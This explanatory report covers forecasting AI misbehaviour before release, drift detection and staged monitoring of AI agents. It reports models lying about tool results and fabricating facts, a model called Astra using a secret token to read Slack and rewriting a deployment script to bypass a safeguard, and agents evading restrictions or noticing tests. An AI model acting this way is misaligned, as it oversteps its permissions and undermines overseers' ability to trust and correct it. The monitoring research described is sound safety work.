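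The third step is an audit, in which an automated system checks the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the testers' list. It might find that the new model did the arithmetic in its web browser and presented this as a search.

The testers then add any important new behaviour to the list, finalise the instructions for grading each behaviour and count how often each one occurs. If a behaviour appears in 20 of every 100,000 simulated replies, they forecast that it will appear at the same rate after release. They freeze these forecasts so that nobody can adjust them later to fit the results. The company can use the forecasts when deciding whether to release the model.

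After release, the testers use the same instructions to grade real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts. This makes the method unusually easy to check, because most safety tests do not predict a number that anyone can later compare with real use. But if the graders miss the same failures before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured failure rates are both too low.

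Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after privacy filters had removed some kinds of traffic. They tracked 20 behaviours, with GPT-5 as the grader. These included prohibited content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and misconduct towards the user, such as lying about a tool's results or about having finished a task.

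OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional tests. This was a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A newer model would be continuing its predecessor's conversations, and might detect that the earlier answers were not in its own style.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

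OpenAI reports that the median forecast across all the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one. But the largest errors were about ten times bigger, and the results for GPT-5.4 varied widely between behaviours. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies.

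| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been useful to a reviewer, because it correctly predicted that the behaviour would become about three times as common. The forecast for fabricated facts would have misled the same reviewer, because the problem was predicted to halve but became somewhat worse.

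Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which cover only prohibited content and use difficult prompts from past conversations in which models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

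Three of the older tests' six misses involved extremist content. The older tests found no failures of this kind in any of the models, so they could not predict a rise or a fall. The simulation's advantage therefore comes partly from detecting failures that the older tests never found. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

It was harder to beat a forecast that takes much less work, which is to assume that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not better on average. The statistical test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

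The assumption did well because many behaviours were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed by less. OpenAI reasonably puts more weight on the large changes, since they matter most to a release decision. But reviewers do not know in advance which behaviours will change, so when the simulation predicts a large change, they still have to decide whether the prediction reflects a real problem or an error.

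The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also weakens the result. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they looked at the outcomes. A reviewer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first set.

The researchers later found two mistakes in their analysis. One had made the older tests' forecasts look worse than they were. The other, a transcription error, favoured the simulation by putting GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With both corrected, the simulation still predicted each behaviour's frequency more accurately than the older tests did (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

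### Calculator hacking and other misses

In calculator hacking, the behaviour in the train-fare example, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. Their automated audit found it when they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, so OpenAI would have had a warning if it had been using the method at the time.

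This is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew what had happened when they ran the simulation. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic, so there was nothing further for the audit to detect in that release.

Calculator hacking also produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the researchers later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would also have been too low, but only by a factor of about three.

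Like any test based on random samples, the simulation misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

The simulation also stops after the new model answers the user's last message. The forecast therefore cannot account for how the model's manner might have changed what the user asked next, or for problems that would have built up over later messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That is somewhat reassuring about the behaviours they tracked, but less so about failures that develop slowly.

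Many of the forecasts depend on the chain of thought as well. To tell whether a model fabricated a fact or made an honest mistake, the grader checks whether the model's reasoning shows that it knew better. If models reveal less in their reasoning, graders will miss more, both in the simulation and after release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are already weakening.

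### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model is used, or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on old conversations with GPT-5.2 and, after GPT-5.4 was released, on conversations people had with it.

When GPT-5.4's own conversations were replayed, the prompts matched real use, so any difference between the simulated and observed rates had to come mainly from the simulation itself. The difference between GPT-5.4's results on the two sets of prompts showed the effect of changing the prompts, because the model and the simulated conditions stayed the same. Errors from the simulation and from the changed prompts can partly cancel out, so a forecast that looks accurate may contain both.

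Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the real conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, better engineering should remove many of the worst misses, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether it does.

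Changed prompts mattered less in this experiment, but all four models belonged to one series and people used them for similar purposes. The researchers caution that their results do not show that the method will work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if a company gives its chatbot control of users' email accounts for the first time, it will have no old conversations with email requests to replay.

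Even without a new feature, the choice of conversations affects the forecasts. The rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts.

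### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task, and the files and services may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems would be dangerous, because it might delete data or leak a password during the test.

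Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model writes the response the real tool would probably have given. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

When the second model had little information to work from, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. After that, the judge chose the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

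The simulated failure rates were also close to the real ones when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions. OpenAI reports that the method predicted more misalignment for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI has since used the method on Astra. For the system card, it had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete the final turn of the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. It counted serious misbehaviour, defined as an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

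The flagged cases also show what kind of trouble to expect. When a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, a safeguard blocked it from deploying unreviewed code, so it rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception. These situations arose from work that OpenAI's staff had asked for, so nobody had to invent them.

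However, Astra seemed to suspect a test more often than the figures for GPT-5.2 suggested it would. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, though that last comparison is imperfect because the original sessions came from a mixture of models. OpenAI puts more weight on the side-by-side test, in which the judge mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. The simulation was less convincing than the earlier one by that measure too.

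OpenAI also checked whether evaluation awareness could explain Astra's better behaviour. When it excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. The improvement therefore does not seem to depend on tasks where Astra's reasoning showed awareness, but this comparison cannot rule out an effect from awareness that did not appear in its reasoning.

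### What outsiders can do, and what the method needs

An outside auditor cannot normally replay a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The researchers who built WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new replies in 100,000 of these conversations.

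The forecasts were less accurate but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time; guessing would be right about half the time. Outsiders also usually lack the full chain of thought. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, although that difference could be due to chance.

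WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it might work less well for other companies' models. It also lacks sessions in which an agent uses tools, so an auditor could not use it to repeat the Codex experiment. Newer public collections could help with both problems, but someone would first have to record the conversations and get permission to share them.

Developers depend on earlier use in the same way, because deployment simulation, a test before release, takes its questions from monitoring of the previous model. Only monitoring of the new model can show whether the simulation's forecasts were right. A company launching its first chatbot has no earlier conversations to replay, and the developer of an open-weight model may have none either. Even a company with a billion users has no suitable conversations when it adds a new feature. It could release the feature to a small group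 and replay their conversations before a wider release, but it would have no forecast for those first users.

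## What changes after release, and how soon can the change be detected?

A forecast made before release describes a model, its users and the world around them at one moment. All three can change afterwards, and a system's failure rate can rise even if the model stays the same. How soon a monitor can detect the rise depends mainly on how often the failure occurs and how quickly someone can establish that an answer was wrong.

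### Inputs, right answers and the system itself

Let x stand for an input, such as a patient's record or a user's question, and y for the right answer to it. Statisticians write the mix of inputs as P(x), and the probability that each answer is right for a given input as P(y|x). Either can change while the system stays the same, or the developer can change the system.

P(x) changes when a system receives different cases. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes such a change at a hospital where researchers were studying models that predict deaths around the time of surgery. During the first wave, the hospital did fewer planned operations and its surgical patients were sicker. After the second wave, the mix of patients had almost returned to normal. A chatbot's inputs can drift even if its users stay the same. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation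 of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) points out that people adapt their prompts as they gain experience with a model, but it does not measure by how much.

P(y|x) changes when the right answer for the same input changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before there was a vaccine to predict Covid-19 deaths. Once most patients had been vaccinated, it would dangerously overestimate their risk. A chatbot has the same problem if a user asks about a tax allowance that the government has changed since it was trained.

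The system itself changes when a company adds a tool, rewrites the model's standing instructions, fine-tunes it or moves it to different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues add in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that some providers might quietly switch to a compressed or smaller model to save money or handle busy periods. Some changes are unauthorised. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the three faulty sets of instructions that reached users of its chatbot Grok in 2025.

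### What hospitals have measured

The best evidence comes from hospitals, because they usually find out later whether a prediction was right. The most closely studied case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

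*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Its AUC, the chance that it ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

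This was substantially worse than Epic had reported, but does not show the model deteriorated after release. The two sides partly measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. Results also varied widely between validation studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

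The pandemic caused a clearer change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched the model off because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that Covid-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The same temperature no longer indicated the same probability of bacterial sepsis, which is a change in P(y|x).

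*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares sepsis alerts before and after the first Covid-19 case in each health system. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, so these counts do not show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. A change in P(x) can therefore look much like a change in P(y|x) until someone checks the outcomes. At Michigan, the hospital learned of the problem from nurses, who complained about too many alerts. It paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19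 patient.

Models become less accurate even without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients from the later period, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

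Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original in all four systems. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to send an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Epic also reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

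### Language models that change without notice

Chatbots seldom have an equivalent of the hospital record, so there is less evidence about whether their answers get worse. Outsiders have measured how often the model behind a service changes, which is a narrower question. Many companies build products on models they access through an online connection called an API. Providers typically offer fixed versions of these models, so a customer who has tested one can expect it to stay the same.

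Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to check for changes. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, a word or fragment of a word, in reply. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because the hardware handles other people's requests at the same time. The researchers therefore average the probabilities over several replies from each of two periods and measure the gap between the averages. They then shuffle the replies between the periods many times, recalculating the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, they conclude that the system has changed.

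In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer replies. The researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months. They found nine likely changes at Fireworks, or 2.2 a year for each service, compared with 0.8 a year for each service at Chutes.

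Only 23% of the services that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the model assigns to its words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the words themselves, and tests it on 131 services. The method searches for prompts whose answers change a lot when the model changes slightly, then sends those prompts repeatedly.

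Neither method shows whether a change did any harm. New hardware could trigger an alarm without making the answers worse, while a faulty search tool might go unnoticed because the test prompts never make the model use it.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Developers can detect changes in P(x) without knowing any right answers. They keep a sample of inputs from when they tested the system, take a second sample from recent use, and run a statistical test of whether both could have come from the same distribution. Records and images are too complicated to compare directly, so developers first reduce each one to a short list of numbers, often the model's own predictions.

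Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested shift detection on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks. They found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. They did find one when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. They detected no shift across the pandemic months as a whole, but found one in April 2020 when they used a rolling 14-day window.

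Input drift often doesn't measurably worsen a model's performance, because the model may handle the new inputs as well as the old ones. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) covers 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after Covid-19 reached a hospital group near Toronto. The drift detector flagged the change in the images, but the average AUC of a model that looks for 14 conditions stayed about the same.

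How different the inputs look to a person is also a poor guide to how much the change will harm the model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Moving the digit within the picture was arguably the mildest distortion to a human viewer, but it was the only one that consistently made the model fail.

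Comparing inputs can also miss real drift if the samples are small. With 500 X-rays in each sample, Kore and colleagues could not detect even large increases in the share of male patients. With 4,000 they could detect a 40% increase, but a small clinic might take months to produce that many X-rays.

A harmful change can also leave the inputs unchanged. The vaccine made the old death predictions wrong without necessarily changing the patients' scans, and a bad software update can make a chatbot's answers worse while its users keep asking the same questions. Input drift is most useful as a reason to look more closely. Kore and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to pay for the correct answers and measure performance again.

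### How many cases it takes to detect a rise in failures

To measure harm, someone has to label a sample of cases according to whether the system got each one right. Testing every week for a rise in the failure rate makes a false alarm more likely over time, because each test has some chance of raising one. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary test designed to raise a false alarm 10% of the time. It kept to that rate when they applied it once, but when they reapplied it as data came in, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly exceeded 10%.

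Sequential tests avoid this because their design allows for continuous checking. The classic one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score S that starts at zero and changes after each labelled case:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the latest result if the failure rate has risen, divided by its probability if the rate has not. Suppose a system normally fails in 1% of cases and its developer wants to detect a rise to 2%. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score. A success is slightly less likely, 98% instead of 99%, so it subtracts about 0.010, and it takes about 68 successes to offset one failure.

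While the rate stays at 1%, the score tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. After the rate doubles, the score tends to rise. The score can't go below zero because years of good performance would then build up a deficit that later failures would have to cancel before they could raise an alarm.

The monitor raises an alarm when the accumulated likelihood ratio reaches a threshold, here one million. On the logarithmic scale of the score, that is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. This setting keeps false alarms to about one in a million cases or fewer. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the average delay after a change is then approximately

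ln(threshold) / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that each case adds to the score once the change has happened. In this example, 2% of cases add 0.693 and 98% subtract 0.010, so D is about 0.0039. Dividing 13.8 by 0.0039 gives roughly 3,500 labelled cases. By then the system has failed about 70 times, when its developer would have expected 35.

A cleverer method would not shorten the delay much. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the statistician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms have to be very rare. A lower threshold would shorten the delay, but it would also cause many more false alarms. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm score, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. If the developer cut the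 threshold from a million to a thousand, the monitor would detect the change twice as fast but could raise about a thousand times as many false alarms.

When failures are rarer, a doubling in their rate takes proportionally longer to detect. Successes provide almost no information, so detecting the doubling still takes about 70 failures, and these take longer to accumulate. The table uses the same threshold throughout.

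| Failure rate before and after | Labelled cases needed | Time at 1,000 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 3,500 | 3.5 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 36,000 | 5 weeks |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 360,000 | 1 year |
| 1 in a million to 2 in a million | 36 million | 98 years |

A larger change takes fewer cases to detect. If the failure rate jumped from 1% to 10%, the monitor would need only about 100 cases. Detection is also faster when each observation is more informative. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up in an answer. Each token provides about 900 times as much evidence as a case in the 1%-to-2% example, so the fastest possible detector would need only a token or two.

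A company with a billion messages a day could use another model as a grader to label them all, collecting 36 million labels in less than an hour. This would be useful only if the grader were extremely accurate. Suppose it catches every real failure but also wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. Every million messages would then produce about a thousand false flags, which would almost hide a rise from one real failure to two. By the same formula, the company would need about 28 billion messages, or four weeks of traffic, to detect the rise.

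### Tracking the error rate directly

Basic CUSUM requires the developer to specify the failure rates before and after the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that works without these rates being specified and ignores any shift that leaves the error rate within an agreed limit.

Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of 1,000 labelled cases before release. The true rate could be higher, so the developer calculates an upper bound, say 12.5%. The developer then decides how large an increase to tolerate, say five percentage points, which sets the limit at 17.5%. After release, the developer recalculates a lower bound on the error rate as each new label arrives. The monitor raises an alarm once that lower bound exceeds 17.5%.

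The calculation accounts for continuous checking. The developer can set the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5%, for example, and that guarantee holds however long the system stays in use and whatever kind of shift occurs. But the method requires a limit on the severity assigned to any single error, so it is poorly suited to failures whose harm has no obvious upper limit.

If conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent problem. If a system fails in 1% of its first 100,000 cases and 2% of the next 100,000, the average is only 1.5%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur on average rather than the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar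 and Ramdas, 2023) shows that with a related method, larger increases in error are detected sooner.

### When labels arrive late or never

All these tests count labelled cases, so the time a label takes to arrive adds to the delay. When the Toronto model predicts that a patient will survive the next two weeks, the hospital must wait two weeks to confirm it. If a hospital labelled 1,000 such predictions a day and the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the alarm would come after about 17 days instead of three and a half. By then the model would have made more than 17,000 predictions after the change.

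The way labels are assigned can also change. Finlayson and colleagues note that when US hospitals received different payments for sepsis than for other causes of death, recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose measurably. A monitor that used those diagnoses as the correct answers could report that a model had become worse when only the recording of diagnoses had changed.

If labels from people are available but expensive, a developer can combine a few of them with many cheaper labels from another model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the human labels to estimate the error in the model's labels and correct for it. Suppose a grading model finds errors in 3% of a large set of answers. On a small random sample that people have also checked, it finds errors in 2% while the people find them in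 3%. The grader's estimate is one percentage point too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 4%. The correction works even if the grader is poor, but a poor grader saves little time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. At each step they had one true label and 15 unlabelled answers. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. A monitor using only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined method did so at about step 500. With GPT-4.1, the strongest grader they tried, the combined method raised the alarm at about step 450, still about 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit.

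Some methods use no true labels. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods have to assume the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is difficult to verify without labels. In their test on images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, but the method without labels never raised an alarm. Kore and colleagues point out that automatic labels have a related weakness, because the shift that affects the monitored model may also affect the system that produces the labels. For many chatbot conversations, nobody establishes the right answer, so a developer may have no independent way to tell that the monitored model and the labeling system have started making the same mistake.

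## How does live monitoring work, and what does it cost?

Drift tests can show that a system's failure rate has risen, while live monitoring looks for the individual sessions in which something is going wrong, ideally soon enough for someone to step in. At a large company, this means finding a handful of dangerous exchanges among millions of harmless ones. It would cost too much to have experts or the strongest models read everything, so developers monitor in stages. Cheap automatic checks run on all activity, and slower, more expensive checks run only on what the cheap ones flag.

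### From raw activity to a human decision

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a live monitoring system for activity inside the company. Its four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human response follows these layers. The system is meant to detect misalignment and unauthorised actions by agents early enough for responders to keep an incident from escalating.

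An example using Heron, the hypothetical chatbot that passed through five gates, shows what each layer might contribute. Suppose Heron's developer builds a pipeline with the same layers, and an engineer asks Heron to find out why a program keeps crashing. Heron finds a password in a settings file and uses it to open a customer database the engineer never mentioned.

A monitor can examine only what the developer has recorded. A full log would contain the engineer's request, Heron's chain of thought, every command it ran and every result. But large services run on many machines, and Rao and colleagues list scattered logs among the barriers to monitoring. Part of Heron's log might be on the engineer's laptop and the rest on a server. In March 2026 OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the remainder came mainly from custom or local setups.

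The activation probe is the cheapest check. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Developers fit the weights to examples they have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe adds almost no computation to running the model, which has to compute the activations anyway. A single token can score high by chance, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged the scores over several consecutive tokens when they trained Anthropic's probes.

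Probes can look for a model's own misconduct as well as for dangerous requests from users. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire trained probes that detect the signal in real time.

A high score doesn't show what Heron did, so the developer passes the session to a model-based reviewer, a language model that reads the record and judges whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reviewer could notice that the engineer had asked about a crash and hadn't mentioned customer records. But the record may not be enough to judge the behaviour, because the engineer's team might own the database. An investigative agent could check the access permissions and find out whether any data left the company. An automated investigation could then search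 other sessions for the same behaviour and assemble a timeline. A person uses these findings to decide whether to cancel the password, suspend Heron's access, warn customers or close the case.

The developer must also choose which checks run before an action and which run afterwards. A monitor that approves each action in advance can prevent harm, but it makes the agent wait. If the monitor takes two seconds to review each of 300 actions, the task takes ten minutes longer. If the monitor reads the session only at the end, the engineer loses no time, but Heron may already have copied the database. A developer might require advance approval only for the most dangerous actions, such as using a password or deleting files.

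The reviewer's judgement depends partly on how much evidence it has. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought can help a great deal, because it may reveal an intention before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended using this evidence but warned that it might be fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, by December 2026, some of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. Visible reasoning is becoming a weaker signal, which makes probes and records of actions more important.

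### What OpenAI found in its own traffic

In March 2026, OpenAI described findings from an earlier version of its internal monitoring. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that this version used GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer, at maximum reasoning effort. The model read everything a coding agent had seen and done, including the agent's chain of thought, and OpenAI sent more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

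The monitor found agents trying to upload files to the public internet and working around restrictions that blocked a user's goal. OpenAI attributed much of this to agents being too eager to finish the task, especially when the user's request had unintentionally encouraged it. By then the company had not detected any real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. It also published six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct from the previous six months.

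The March monitor flagged every case that staff had reported independently, and some they had not. This is good evidence that it rarely missed what an attentive user would notice, but much weaker evidence about misconduct that is hard to notice, because staff would not have reported it.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions can reveal cases the monitors missed, but like random testing before release, it would seldom turn up a very rare problem. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic and also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where it knows what they should have found.

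Critics of the March system also asked whether a model could safely review sessions by another copy of itself, since both might overlook the same problem and a scheming model could decide not to report the other copy. OpenAI's staff agreed that this was a concern. They said that several monitors, including older models, reviewed each session. For now, they thought it made sense to rely mainly on the strongest models because most of the misconduct they saw came from overeagerness to complete tasks, though this reasoning holds only while that remains the main problem.

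### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when bad interactions are rare. Suppose a service handles a million interactions, 10 of them bad, and its monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 bad interactions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so someone who reviews every flagged case will find that fewer than one in a hundred is bad.

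The general formula for the share of flags that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the prevalence of bad interactions, c is the share of them that the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. In this example p is one in 100,000 and f is one in 1,000, so false alarms outnumber the bad interactions by 100 to one before the monitor has missed anything. Raising c to 100% would add one true flag and leave the 1,000 false ones. Cutting f to 0.01% would remove 900 of them.

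A second stage can remove most of the false flags before a person reviews the rest. If a stronger model checks the 1,009 flagged cases and keeps 95% of the true flags but only 1% of the false ones, about 9 true flags and 10 false ones remain. Nearly half of the cases that reach a person are then real.

Adding a reviewer slightly lowers the catch rate. The first monitor flags 90% of real cases and the reviewer confirms 95% of those, so the two stages together catch 85.5%. Developers can compensate by making the first monitor more sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to flag the vast majority of the harmful examples in the company's internal test data. Flagged exchanges went to a stronger classifier instead of being refused, so the extra false alarms used some computing but did not immediately interrupt users.

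The reviewer's 1% false-flag rate has to hold for the cases the first monitor sends it, which are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. Both monitors might wrongly flag a toxicologist's question about lethal doses, for example. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic could wrongly flag 20% of these difficult cases. That would leave about 200 false flags alongside the 9 true ones, so only about 4% of the cases reaching a person would be real. To predict the staff's workload, a developer has to measure the reviewer's false-flag rate on the first monitor's false alarms.

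Two stages also don't solve the problem for much rarer failures. If only one interaction in a million were bad, the original pair of monitors would produce an average of 0.86 true flags and 10 false ones per million interactions. About one flag in 13 would be real, and the one bad interaction would have a 14.5% chance of going unflagged.

### What screening costs in computing

Using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of running a service, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic's work on classifiers both reduce this cost by screening cheaply first, an arrangement that engineers call a cascade. Its average cost per interaction is

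s + qr

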